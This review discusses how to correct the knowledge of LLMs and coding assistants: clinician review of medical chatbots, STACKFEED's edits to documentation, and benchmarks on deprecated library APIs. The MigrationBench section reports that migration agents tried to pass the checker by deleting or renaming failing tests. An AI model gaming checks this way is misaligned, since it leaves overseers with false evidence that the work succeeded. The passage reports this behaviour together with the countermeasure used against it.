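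The reviewers' corrections change the whole system rather than one reply. For instance, reviewers noticed that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and the company adjusted the threshold. Scult and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, report that this reduced false alarms without causing the model to miss more real emergencies.

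The model that chooses what clinicians see is the weak point. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such automatic judges on pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a planted error. The judges had to give the faulty note the lower score, so guessing would succeed half the time. Eight judge designs succeeded on 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but on only 50–63% when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions did not make them usable for finding omissions.

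Fox and colleagues improved the judge by having it first list the facts established in the consultation, then check the note for each one. The better-performing version caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. It still missed most notes with omissions, so the random sample is important for finding what the automatic scores miss. Doctors could try the same approach by writing down, before they read a draft, the two or three points the reply must contain. This would take some of the time the draft was meant to save, and it would make most sense for messages about new symptoms.

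### When approval becomes a formality

One reason to keep doctors in the process is that they have knowledge the model lacks. Surgeons know their own fasting rules, and clinicians know which tests their clinic can arrange. Most corrections in CataractBot added something missing from the documents. A more capable model would still lack these facts, because they are not in its training data or knowledge base until someone writes them down.

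The other main argument for clinician review is accountability. Diagnosis and treatment are regulated activities, and Vedadi and colleagues designed their system so that a licensed doctor remains responsible for both. This gives patients someone to hold to account and gives the doctor a reason to take care. But responsibility does not by itself make a reviewer more attentive. Supervisors in the study were told to act as if they were accountable for the outcome, yet their edits to AMIE's notes made the diagnosis worse more often than better.

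Review can turn into a formality, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 3 of every 100 answers are wrong, as in ASHABot's pilot, and the reviewer catches a third of the errors, as in Biro's experiment. At CataractBot's 15 to 20 seconds per answer, a doctor spends about half an hour reviewing 100 answers and corrects one. The other two wrong answers reach patients with a doctor's approval, which makes patients more likely to believe them. If the software reuses approved answers, later patients will get the same errors. These rates come from different settings, and a single correction may well be worth half an hour if it prevents serious harm, but few doctors would stay alert through such work.

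A rising approval rate like CataractBot's can mean better answers or laxer checking. If e is the share of answers that are wrong and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, then, leaving aside false alarms, they correct this share of answers:

c = e × d

If 12% of answers are wrong and reviewers catch half the errors, they correct 6% of answers and approve 94%. If they become less attentive and catch only a quarter of the errors, they correct 3% and approve 97%, although the answers are no better.

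A hospital could measure d by occasionally putting drafts with known errors into the review queue, with software to stop them from reaching patients. Reviewers would need to know that this happens, though not when. The hospital could then estimate the true error rate as c divided by d and learn which kinds of error its doctors miss. It could also send fewer routine answers for review and give doctors more time for the rest. Answers about parking, for example, hardly need a surgeon to review them. A doctor may need to read a parent's message about a vomiting child before seeing any draft.

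## STACKFEED, which rewrites documentation from error reports

A compiler checks every program equally strictly, while a busy doctor may approve a draft without noticing the mistake in it. Kirtania and colleagues built STACKFEED to turn automatic error reports into edits of the documentation that a coding assistant reads. STACKFEED changes the existing documents, whereas MemPrompt and PatchRAG store corrections separately and CataractBot puts them in a new document. ERASE also changes existing documents, but in response to news articles rather than wrong answers.

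### A missing question mark

The main example is in Pony, a programming language with so few users that language models have seen little Pony code in training. The assistant had to write a function that counts the pairs of equal numbers in a list. Its program compared the numbers at positions i and j with this line:

`if ns(i) == ns(j) then`

The line does not compile, although it looks reasonable. Looking up position i fails if the list is too short, and Pony has strict rules for partial functions, which are functions that can fail. *Errors*, a page of Pony's official tutorial, explains these rules. A programmer must put a question mark after every call to a partial function. The function containing the call must either catch the failure with a `try` block or have a question mark in its own first line, which makes it partial too.

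The compiler reported that question marks were missing in three places: both lookups and the function's first line. Versions of Pony before 0.16.0 did not require the mark after a call, so the model may have learned that style from older programs.

Along with the task, the assistant had received four documents, which covered arrays (Pony's ordinary lists), persistent vectors, Fibonacci numbers and dice. The relevant one was builtin-array.md. It described the array functions but gave no clear guidance on which of them can fail. STACKFEED repaired it in five steps:

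1. A language model in the role of critic read the task, the program, the compiler's messages and the four documents. It wrote an explanation of the error with a small corrected example.
2. The critic picked builtin-array.md as the document that should have prevented the error.
3. It merged its notes on that file into one general instruction: state which array functions can fail and how to use the question mark.
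4. A second model, working as the file's editor, added a section. The new text explains that a lookup fails when the position is out of range, and shows one with a question mark inside a `try` block.
5. The software had the assistant attempt a set of problems with the edited documentation and recorded the share it solved.

The `try` block is the safer repair to teach. Adding a question mark to the function's first line would also have fixed the compiler error, but then all the code that calls the function would have needed changes.

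### Finding the document at fault

A compiler message points to a line of the program, so the critic has to connect that line to a gap in the documentation. Kirtania and colleagues instruct it to consider what each retrieved file is about and whether the missing information belongs there. A file is not at fault if the information fits better in another one. The critic should choose as few files as possible, rarely more than two out of five, and if it chooses two, they must have contributed to the error in different ways. It can also request a new file if no existing one is suitable.

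These rules keep the same paragraph from appearing in a dozen documents. That works for missing information, which only has to be added in one place, but wrong information has to be removed everywhere it appears. The rules would therefore be risky at the clinic, where both the patient guide and the leaflet had the pharmacy's old closing time.

Merging the notes helps the edits apply to new problems. Suppose one program omits the question mark when reading from an array and another omits it when changing an array. Separate notes might lead to two narrow warnings, but a merged note can give the rule behind both. Kirtania and colleagues call the merged note a "partial gradient", by analogy with training, where a gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. The analogy is loose, because the note is only a paragraph of advice and following it may not help, so the software has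 to test every edit.

Each file has its own editor, which can replace, add or delete a chunk. The editor looks at the result of each change before deciding on the next. In the preprint, Kirtania and colleagues say they used chunk edits rather than asking a model to rewrite everything at once because the whole knowledge base would not fit into a prompt and models have trouble writing out very long documents. Chunk edits are also easy for a person to review, since software can list exactly what the editor added and removed.

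### Trying out different edits

The aim is to find K*, the version of the knowledge base with which the assistant answers the most questions correctly:

K* = argmax_K (1/|Q|) Σ g(M(q, Γ(q, K)))

The sum runs over all questions q in a set Q of size |Q|. As before, Γ retrieves chunks from K and the model M writes the answer. The score g is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

STACKFEED searches a tree of possible versions of the documentation, because there are too many to try them all. The root is the original documentation, each branch is a set of edits, and each node is the version those edits produce. The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which *PromptAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had used to improve a single prompt.

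In each round, the search follows the most promising branches down from the root. At the end of that path, the critic and editors produce several new versions. The search continues from the best of them, adding further edits until it reaches the depth limit. The software then updates its record of every branch on the path with the scores that followed. At each node, the most promising branch is the one with the highest value of

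V(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a))

V(a) is the average result of the paths through branch a. A path's result is the sum of the scores of the versions along it. N is the number of visits to the node, and n(a) is the number of times the search has taken branch a. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Kirtania and colleagues set c to 2.5, as Wang and colleagues had.

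Suppose the search has started from the original documentation four times and has tried three different edits, with these invented results:

| Edit | Times tried | Average result | Bonus for rarely tried edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.28 | 2.08 | 2.36 |
| B | 1 | 0.12 | 2.94 | 3.06 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 2.94 | 3.14 |

The search takes C next, although A has the best average. If the new path through C has a result of 0.40, C's average rises to 0.30 and overtakes A's.

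In this example the bonus matters far more than the results, and the same was probably true of the Pony experiment, where scores during the search were low. At such scores, the formula divides the effort almost evenly among the first edits, however well they do. Kirtania and colleagues ran only five rounds, compared with Wang and colleagues' 12, so the search had little time to concentrate on the best branch. It could test at most 45 versions, because each step was limited to three new versions and each path to three steps.

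### Three programming tests and one on the news

The Pony problems come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. In *EVOR*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected 113 of them and wrote a solution to each. They also prepared about 18 test cases per problem on average, using scripts that ChatGPT drafted and people checked. Kirtania and colleagues used 108 of the problems.

Two more sets use altered versions of popular Python libraries, SciPy for scientific computing and TensorFlow for machine learning. A model might already have seen a real update in training, so Su and colleagues invented their own. They gave functions new names, such as "pile" for "stack", merged pairs of similar functions and created new classes. They also wrote documentation for the altered versions, but Kirtania and colleagues instead gave the assistant the original documentation, which was now wrong.

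The fourth set, CLARK-news, contains the news articles and questions that Li and colleagues used to test ERASE. Its changing facts come from Wikidata, a public database that records when each fact was true. A compiler cannot check answers about the news, so the feedback came from the known answers.

| | Documents | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony | 601 | 31 | 32 | 45 |
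| Altered SciPy | 3,921 | 22 | 22 | 98 |
| Altered TensorFlow | 5,859 | 9 | 9 | 26 |
| CLARK-news | 138 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

For the programming sets, Kirtania and colleagues first ran the assistant on every problem. They divided the failures among the three groups and put all the successes in the test group. Test accuracy therefore reflects both the problems the edits fixed and any they broke. A net gain of five could mean five fixed and none broken, or nine fixed and four broken. The paper gives only the overall accuracy, so we don't know how many problems the edits broke.

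### How many more problems the assistant solved

For comparison, Kirtania and colleagues built PromptAgent-E, which runs a separate copy of PromptAgent for each document that the retriever returned for at least two training questions. Each copy receives only the failures that involved its document. PromptAgent-E has no critic that examines all the documents together to decide which one is at fault.

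The table gives accuracy in percent on the test questions. The last column gives STACKFEED's gain over the unedited documents as a number of questions.

| Test set | Model | Unedited | PromptAgent-E | STACKFEED | Extra questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony | GPT-4 Turbo | 30.0 | 32.2 | 37.0 | 3 of 45 |
| | GPT-4o | 31.4 | 34.2 | 42.3 | 5 of 45 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 35.4 | 36.1 | 45.6 | 5 of 45 |
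| SciPy | GPT-4 Turbo | 52.0 | 53.4 | 59.4 | 7 of 98 |
| | GPT-4o | 54.1 | 55.3 | 61.6 | 7 of 98 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 53.4 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 7 of 98 |
| TensorFlow | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.9 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 6 of 26 |
| | GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.0 | 55.3 | 6 of 26 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 6 of 26 |
| CLARK-news | GPT-4 Turbo | 26.3 | 28.8 | 37.3 | 7 of 60 |
| | GPT-4o | 28.8 | 30.0 | 40.4 | 7 of 60 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 30.9 | 31.3 | 43.0 | 7 of 60 |

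Ten percentage points on Pony is only four or five of its 45 test problems. Across all four sets, STACKFEED added 23 to 25 correct answers out of 229, depending on the model, and beat PromptAgent-E by 15 to 18. Its scores had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.7 points, which probably describe repeated runs on the same questions. If so, they don't measure how much the scores would change with different test problems.

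STACKFEED came first in all 12 comparisons, which is more persuasive than any single figure. The comparisons are not independent, though, because the three models answered the same questions. In the preprint, Kirtania and colleagues also tested Ring, another little-used language, and accuracy rose from 30.8% to 36.8%, or by about two problems out of 39.

On all four sets, GPT-4 Turbo with edited documents outscored the newer GPT-4.1 with the originals, so editing the documentation helped more than this change of model. All three models are now old, and a current one would probably start from a higher score, perhaps partly because the tests were in its training data. Su and colleagues suspected this of CodeLlama, which scored 80.2% without any documentation on an older set of problems about an invented library.

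STACKFEED's largest gain is on TensorFlow, where it solved six extra problems, but PromptAgent-E solved four or five extra. Choosing the right document seems to have mattered less there.

It mattered more in SciPy, where PromptAgent-E damaged a document about sparse matrices (tables of numbers that are mostly zeros) by adding sections on a search procedure and on converting probabilities to standard scores. It added them because the retriever had returned that document for questions about those functions. STACKFEED's addition to the same document stayed on the subject, warning programmers not to assume that a custom sparse-matrix class has an `nnz` attribute and suggesting `count_nonzero()` instead.

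This edit shows how little information an error report may contain, because it refers programmers to the custom class's own documentation, which the assistant did not have. A failed call shows that an old name no longer works, but often doesn't show the new one. In the preprint's formal description, the critic receives the right answer as well as the feedback. But the critic's prompt has places for the task, test code, program, feedback and retrieved files, and no separate place for a right answer, so it is unclear how often the critic had the new name and how often it had to guess.

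Kirtania and colleagues report whether the assistant's answers improved, but they don't report checking whether the edits were true. The matching documentation that Su and colleagues wrote would have been ideal for this, because researchers could have compared each new statement with it and counted how many were true.

### Most of the original errors remained

Kirtania and colleagues also measured two qualities of the edited documents, completeness and coherence. Completeness is the assistant's accuracy on the training questions after the edits, so it shows how much of the feedback took effect. For coherence, a language model compares the changes with the original document and rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit its subject.

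| Completeness / coherence | Pony | SciPy | TensorFlow | CLARK-news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptAgent-E, GPT-4 Turbo | 3.2% / 1.86 | 33.3% / 2.0 | 33.3% / 4.0 | 11.9% / 1 |
| STACKFEED, GPT-4 Turbo | 9.7% / 4.6 | 31.4% / 4.3 | 44.4% / 4.0 | 13.8% / 1 |
| STACKFEED, GPT-4o | 11.4% / 4.67 | 36.7% / 4.67 | 50.1% / 4.0 | 15.4% / 2.33 |
| STACKFEED, GPT-4.1 | 13.5% / 4.6 | 41.5% / 4.0 | 52.2% / 3.67 | 18.6% / 1 |

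For Pony, STACKFEED with GPT-4 Turbo edited the documentation in response to compiler messages about 31 failed programs, and the assistant then solved only three of the 31 problems. With GPT-4.1 it solved about four. A pharmacist would soon stop sending corrections if nine out of ten failed to fix the answers they addressed.

In the preprint, Kirtania and colleagues suggest that poor retrieval, or too few questions for each document, made the edits hard to learn. The scoring probably contributed too. A program counts as right only if it compiles and passes the tests, and a program in an unfamiliar language may have several faults. An edit that fixes the missing question mark doesn't raise the score if the program still fails for another reason.

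The edits worked about as well on new Pony problems as on the ones that prompted them, so they seem to have added general rules rather than answers to particular exercises. GPT-4 Turbo failed about 31 of the 45 test problems before the edits and solved a net three more after them, the same share of failures as in training. On SciPy, the net gain was about 15% of the failed test problems, roughly half the training figure.

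On CLARK-news, the assistant with GPT-4.1 got 43.0% of the test questions right but only 18.6% of the training questions, although the researchers had drawn both from the same pool. They may have selected the training questions from those the assistant initially got wrong, but they describe doing this only for the programming sets.

### Why edited news articles became incoherent

The coherence scores for CLARK-news ranged from 1 to 2.33, whereas STACKFEED's scores for the programming documents were all above 3.6. Kirtania and colleagues give the example of an article about a king's coronation, which no longer makes sense as a whole when an editor adds the coronation of a new king. They treat this loss of coherence as a trade-off for updating the facts.

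The low scores point to a problem with editing this kind of document. API documentation is supposed to describe how the library works now, so replacing an outdated rule improves it, but a news article describes what happened at a particular time. If an editor replaces the office-holder named in a 2021 article with the person who took over in 2024, the article becomes a false record of 2021. It would be better to leave the article unchanged and add a dated statement about the new office-holder, which is closer to how ERASE stores facts. A clinic's patient guide is like API documentation, while its minutes of past meetings are like news.

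A high coherence score doesn't guarantee that the text is true either, because coherence only measures whether new text fits the document. A well-written paragraph in a guide to the clinic's opening hours could score 5 even if it gave the wrong closing time. The scores may also rest on few examples, since 2.33, 3.67 and 4.67 are all typical averages of three whole numbers.

It is also hard to see how the CLARK-news edits helped with so many test questions. One edit about a missing question mark may fix many programs, since that error can spoil hundreds, but an edit naming a new minister helps only with questions about that minister. Li and colleagues note that at least a few of their articles report several changes at once, so an edit for a training question could sometimes correct the answer to a test question. That seems unlikely to explain seven more correct answers out of 60. Kirtania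 and colleagues do not list the answers that improved.

### One edit achieved almost nothing

Kirtania and colleagues tested whether the search was worthwhile by comparing it with two simpler methods on Pony, using GPT-4.1. In the first, the critic and editors made only one round of edits. The second, a greedy search, continued from the best version at each step and never went back to an earlier one.

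| | Accuracy | Problems solved of 45 | Completeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited documentation | 35.40% | 16 | – | – |
| Single edit | 36.14% | 16 | 9.68% | 4 |
| Greedy search | 41.34% | 19 | 13.96% | 3.34 |
| Tree search | 45.62% | 21 | 13.45% | 4.6 |

The single edit improved accuracy by less than one problem. Greedy search solved two more problems than the single edit, and tree search solved two more than greedy search. The gap between the two searches is too small to show which is better, and they may have had different budgets. Kirtania and colleagues list a maximum depth of five for this comparison, but the tree-search result is identical to the one from the main experiment, which had a depth of three.

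Wang and colleagues provide some outside support for tree search. They also compared it with greedy search, on five tasks and with roughly the same number of prompts for each method. The average score was 75.4 with tree search and 69.8 with greedy search. They were improving short prompts rather than documentation, so the advantage may differ for STACKFEED.

The single edit's poor result matters more for human experts, because a doctor who corrects a chatbot normally does so once, and the correction goes into the knowledge base in one form. STACKFEED's gains on Pony came almost entirely from writing several versions and keeping the one that scored best. A single edit might work better with a doctor's correction than with compiler feedback, since the doctor's correction usually contains the right answer, but nobody has tested this with STACKFEED.

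### Moving software projects to a newer Java

Kirtania and colleagues also tried STACKFEED on a larger task, moving whole software projects from Java 8 to Java 21. The projects came from *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which collected 5,102 of them and selected 300 of the more complex ones. A minimal migration succeeds if the project builds with Java 21 and passes its existing tests. A maximal migration also requires the latest major version of every library the project depends on.

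The agent doing the work could consult a small knowledge base before each edit. Kirtania and colleagues wrote its 47 entries and deliberately left gaps. A typical entry gives an error message, its cause and a fix. STACKFEED used 50 other projects for training and 50 for validation. It added 15 entries, expanded 23 and corrected nine. For example, the entry on running a program with too old a version of Java originally gave a short fix. The edited entry also lists the internal version numbers of Java 17 and Java 21, and explains how to install the newer version or keep the program compatible with the older one.

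| Model | Migration | Original entries | Edited entries | Extra projects of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 43.7% | 46.1% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | Maximal | 18.1% | 23.0% | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | Minimal | 58.8% | 61.7% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Maximal | 26.5% | 28.2% | 5 |

These gains are smaller than in the other tests, even though the knowledge base STACKFEED worked on had deliberate gaps. The agent already received error messages and could retry, so it could correct many mistakes without reading about them first.

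Plain instructions can make a bigger difference. In newer experiments, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 migrate the same 300 projects to Java 17. When told only to make the build work, the model completed 215 minimal migrations but 46 maximal ones. In other set-ups, the researchers told it to update the libraries, gave it a searchable list of current versions, or updated the libraries beforehand. The model completed 160 maximal migrations in the best of these. The STACKFEED test used a different model and target version, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the original low score came largely from omitting a requirement that fits in one sentence of the system prompt.

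Liu and colleagues also had to prevent agents from passing their checker by deleting or renaming failing tests. Their software compares the test names before and after the migration and rejects the result if the names differ or if fewer tests run. Passing is still limited evidence that a project works, since half of the 300 projects have no more than eight test cases.

### A compiler in place of an expert

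Kirtania and colleagues call the compiler an expert, and STACKFEED's prompts describe the feedback as coming from a developer. In the abstract of another conference version, they describe the sources more exactly as "oracles, such as compiler errors or test failures". The design could accept comments from people, but in the experiments all the feedback came from compilers, tests and known answers.

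This matters in practice because the search needs so many verdicts. With 45 versions of the Pony documentation and 32 validation problems, the checker may have to judge up to 1,440 programs. A compiler and a set of tests can do this without keeping anyone waiting. A CataractBot doctor, at 15 to 20 seconds per answer, would need six to eight hours and would have to apply the same standard throughout.

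The pharmacist could do less work by writing down the right answers to 60 common questions once and having a program compare the chatbot's replies with them after each edit. This should work for closing times and telephone numbers. It would be harder for advice such as when to come to hospital, because several answers are acceptable and automatic judges often miss omissions. The method also assumes that each question has one right answer. Where surgeons disagree, as they did about washing hair, the search will edit the documents to match the views of whichever surgeon wrote the list.

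A compiler can reject a missing question mark, but a program that compiles may still count the pairs wrongly, and tests detect this only if they include a suitable case. STACKFEED keeps the version of the documentation with the highest score, so it may keep text that helps the assistant pass but is untrue. A person who knows the library should therefore read the changes before they go into documentation that other people use.

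If a compiler is available, the assistant can also use it directly. The error message in the Pony example shows that the call needs a question mark after it, so a model given the message can probably fix the line on its next attempt. Su and colleagues' system, EVOR, works this way. After each failed program, a model writes a new search query based on the error, and the assistant tries again with newly retrieved material. EVOR also stores programs that ran successfully and pairs each failed program with its error message.

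With ChatGPT, this raised accuracy on Pony from 5.2% to 13.5%. Storing the programs and errors alone raised it only to 6.1%, and changing the query alone raised it to 8.5%. Raw error reports seem to have helped little until the retriever had a better query for finding them. Kirtania and colleagues used the same datasets but did not compare STACKFEED with EVOR, so it is unclear whether rewriting the documentation works better than letting the assistant try again.

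With ChatGPT, EVOR processed about 16,000 tokens on average for each new problem, compared with under 4,000 for a single search of the documentation. STACKFEED does its heavy processing once, when it edits the documentation, and later users need only an ordinary search. For a company whose programmers ask thousands of questions about the same library, editing the documentation could be cheaper in the long run. A current coding agent that can run the compiler would still benefit from good documentation, but mostly by needing fewer attempts.

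### An edit helps only when the retriever finds it

STACKFEED assumes that the retriever returns the right documents. The critic receives only the documents retrieved for the failed question. If the right document wasn't retrieved, the critic may attribute the error to another document, or request a new file that repeats what the unretrieved one already contains. Kirtania and colleagues propose a future system that would either edit a document or adjust the retriever, depending on the error.

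The retriever can also limit the effect of a correct edit. The new section in builtin-array.md is about arrays, but Pony's rule covers every partial function. In an example from Pony's tutorial, the call that converts typed text to a number also needs a question mark. For a question about converting text, the retriever might return the documentation on text rather than arrays. The assistant would then not see the warning and could repeat the mistake, which would lead STACKFEED to add a similar section to another file.

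A rule that applies to the whole language would be better placed in the system prompt, which the model receives with every question. One sentence about partial functions would take up little space there, but a list of all the functions that can fail belongs in the documentation. STACKFEED can edit, add or delete chunks of documentation but cannot change the system prompt. Kirtania and colleagues did not test how many of the Pony errors such a sentence would have prevented.

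## Changed programming libraries and whether models follow the corrected API

Models wrote poor Pony because they had seen little of it. They have seen years of code that uses popular Python libraries, but much of it was written for versions that have since changed. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, had a function called `torch.gels()` that finds the best fit to a set of data. In August 2019 its developers deprecated the function, meaning they advised against using it and would eventually remove it. They recommended `torch.lstsq()` instead, then deprecated that too in June 2021, in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()`.

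Programs that use a library's old API names are still online, and nothing in them marks those names as outdated. If a name changed after a model was trained, the training data may contain only the old one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often models suggest deprecated functions. They collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries, then searched public code for programs that used them. They cut each program off just before the call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5, write the next line. When a model used one of the two functions, it used the deprecated one 25–37% of the time. Most lines used neither, so only about 5% of GPT-3.5's lines called a deprecated function.

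The models chose the old function 70–90% of the time when the surrounding code came from a program that used it, but only 9–18% of the time when the code came from an updated program. Imitating the surrounding code helps in a project that has to stay on an old version, but it will tend to bring the old calls back in a project that is halfway through an update.

### A correction in the prompt

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, give an example from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to draw a violin plot, which shows how values are distributed, and to scale its bandwidth (the smoothness of the outline) to 1.5. The program had to work with Seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o mini wrote:

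`sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)`

Seaborn's developers had deprecated the `bw` setting by then, and the test rejected the line with a message to use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead. The message doesn't explain which of the two scales the bandwidth. An engineer who knows could add a note to the prompt: "In Seaborn 0.13.0, don't use `bw`. To scale the bandwidth, use `bw_adjust`." A model that followed the note would write:

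`sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)`

Wang and colleagues tested an even shorter correction. Whenever a model suggested a deprecated function, their software added a comment to the unfinished program naming the old function and its replacement, then had the model try again. GPT-3.5 switched to the new function in 97.2% of cases, but the smallest model switched in 25.7%. Only 20.5% of GPT-3.5's new lines exactly matched what the original programmer had written. Exact matching is a harsh measure because several different lines can be correct, but Wang and colleagues also found that models often gave the new function the wrong arguments (the values and settings in its brackets).

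*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) tested corrections that no model could have seen in training. GPT-4 generated 161 changes to 54 Python functions, such as a new `reverse` option for a sorting function, and 670 problems based on them. A solution counted only if it passed the tests with the changed function and failed at least one with the original, which excluded programs that did not rely on the change. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

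| Model | No information | Description of the change in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 58.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | 3.2 | 11.8 |

The strict scoring understates how often GPT-4 wrote working programs. With the description, 63.9% of its programs passed the tests, but nearly half of those solved the problem without using the change. A user who only wants a working program may not mind. Using the change matters more if the old way of calling the function no longer works, or if the team has switched to the new way for security reasons.

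### Models adopt the change but get the details wrong

A model may fall back on its training even when the prompt contradicts it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models with 270 real changes to Python libraries. The changes were all released after December 2023, and the models had finished training before then. For each change, a model received a brief description, either with or without full documentation, and had to write a short program demonstrating the new usage. In some runs, it also had to reason step by step and check its program against the documentation.

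Ashik and colleagues report separately how many programs adopted the change and how many of those ran. Combining their counts gives the share of all programs that did both:

| Prompt | All 11 models | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 34% | 57% |
| Description and documentation | 58% | 72% |
| Description, documentation, reasoning and self-check | 67% | 80% |

Even with the fullest prompt, a third of the programs failed, but few failed because the model kept using the old function. Of 2,970 programs, 195 did not adopt the change, and about 32 of those used only the old function. Another 781 adopted the change but did not run, most often because the model used the function incorrectly, such as by giving it the wrong arguments.

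The models had more trouble with functions that stayed in the library but changed in some detail than with new or replaced ones. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change conflicts more strongly with what the model learned, because most of the old usage still looks right. On these functions, GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with the documentation (87 working programs out of 128) than with the description alone (94).

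A program that runs can still give the wrong result, so the true success rates may be lower than those in the table. All 11 models are also old. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes with the arguments, and its training data may already include these changes.

### Showing the model how to call a function

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of information about new and changed functions that an engineer could include in a correction. The main tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, on 1,670 tasks. They included only tasks that the model had failed three times without help.

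| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| The function's source code | 50.0% |
| Examples of its use | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

The explanation probably did so badly because a model can be told what a function does and still get its name wrong. Examples supply the name and show where each argument goes. Five other models, the largest with 32 billion weights, also did better with examples than with just the function's name and parameters.

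Adding the function's name and parameters to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions that had changed, but made almost no difference for entirely new ones. One example of a correct call does not necessarily show what has changed, so the model may still add a setting that no longer exists. The Seaborn note should therefore contain both the corrected line and the warning about `bw`.

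All these scores were measured with the right information already in the prompt. When a retriever had to find it among the entries for other functions, the score with all the information fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even on tasks where the retriever found the right function, the model scored 6.4 points lower than when it received that function's information directly. Liu, Peng and colleagues suggest that the retriever sometimes returned only part of the entry, or that the other functions in the prompt distracted the model.

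### Writing code for a specified version

Many projects cannot use the latest version of a library, so a model also has to know which API rules apply to which version. *GitChameleon 2.0* contains 328 problems involving 26 Python libraries, and each problem requires a specific library version. Most of these versions came out between 2021 and 2023, and the models had probably seen code for them in training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

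| Model | No documentation | Retrieved documentation | Error message from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the best result with documentation, at 59.4%. The retriever found only about half of the relevant documents, so better retrieval might have raised all the scores with documentation.

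Error messages helped these three models more than documentation did. The comparison is uneven, because a model that received an error message also got a second attempt, and the test that produced the message was related to the hidden tests that decided the score. But working programmers have the same advantage, since they can run their code and read the error. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% of the problems when it could search the web, and 55.3% when Misra and colleagues also let it run code.

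The newest models in these tests date from mid-2025. Current models would probably score higher, especially in a coding agent, which can run programs and inspect the installed library. Such an agent may find an API's new name by itself, but it is less likely to discover that the team has decided to avoid a function that still works.

### Editing the weights instead

A team that runs an open model on its own machines can try to correct the model itself. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of changing the weights of three small coding models to replace a deprecated function. Well-known methods for editing facts about people and places did badly. These methods rely on facts with a clear subject, such as who is president of a country, but the link between an unfinished program and the right function is much less direct.

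The most successful of the ten was AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and concentrates them where they have the most effect. It taught the models the new function but disrupted much else. Lin and colleagues therefore developed AdaLoRA-L, which first measures how much each layer of the model contributes to predicting each function's name. It then edits only the layers that matter specifically for the function being corrected, leaving those that matter for every function unchanged. An edit takes about four seconds.

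They compared both methods with ReplaceAPI, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues that does not change the model's weights. ReplaceAPI searches the model's output for a deprecated function, replaces the function's name, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from there. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B in percent.

| Method | New function in the edited example | New function in a different program | Unrelated calls unchanged |
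|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.7 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

After an AdaLoRA edit, the model changed about half of its calls to unrelated functions. Some of the changed calls may still have been correct, but a team would have to test them to know. AdaLoRA-L changed far fewer, but still about one in nine.

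Lin and colleagues argue that editing has an advantage over ReplaceAPI because the edited model learns how to use the new function, not only its name. However, the edit seems to have taught the model one line of code rather than how to use the function in general. On the edited examples, AdaLoRA-L reproduced the whole correct line in 63.9% of cases, compared with 22.8% for ReplaceAPI, but it had seen those lines in training. In different programs that needed the same function, it got the whole line right in 21.4% of cases and ReplaceAPI in 22.8%. ReplaceAPI was also slightly ahead on the other two models.

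The two papers disagree about whether customers of a black-box model, who can't edit its weights, can use ReplaceAPI. Wang and colleagues rule it out because users don't control how the model generates text, while Lin and colleagues recommend it for closed models. Customers can use it if the service lets them write the beginning of the model's reply. If it doesn't, they can still detect the old API name and send the request again with a correction, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

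These customers mainly give up speed. An edited model needs no list of deprecated functions and no second attempt. On Qwen2.5-Coder, AdaLoRA-L took an average of 1.56 seconds per completion and ReplaceAPI took 3.31. The difference matters for a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, but much less for an agent that works on a task for several minutes.

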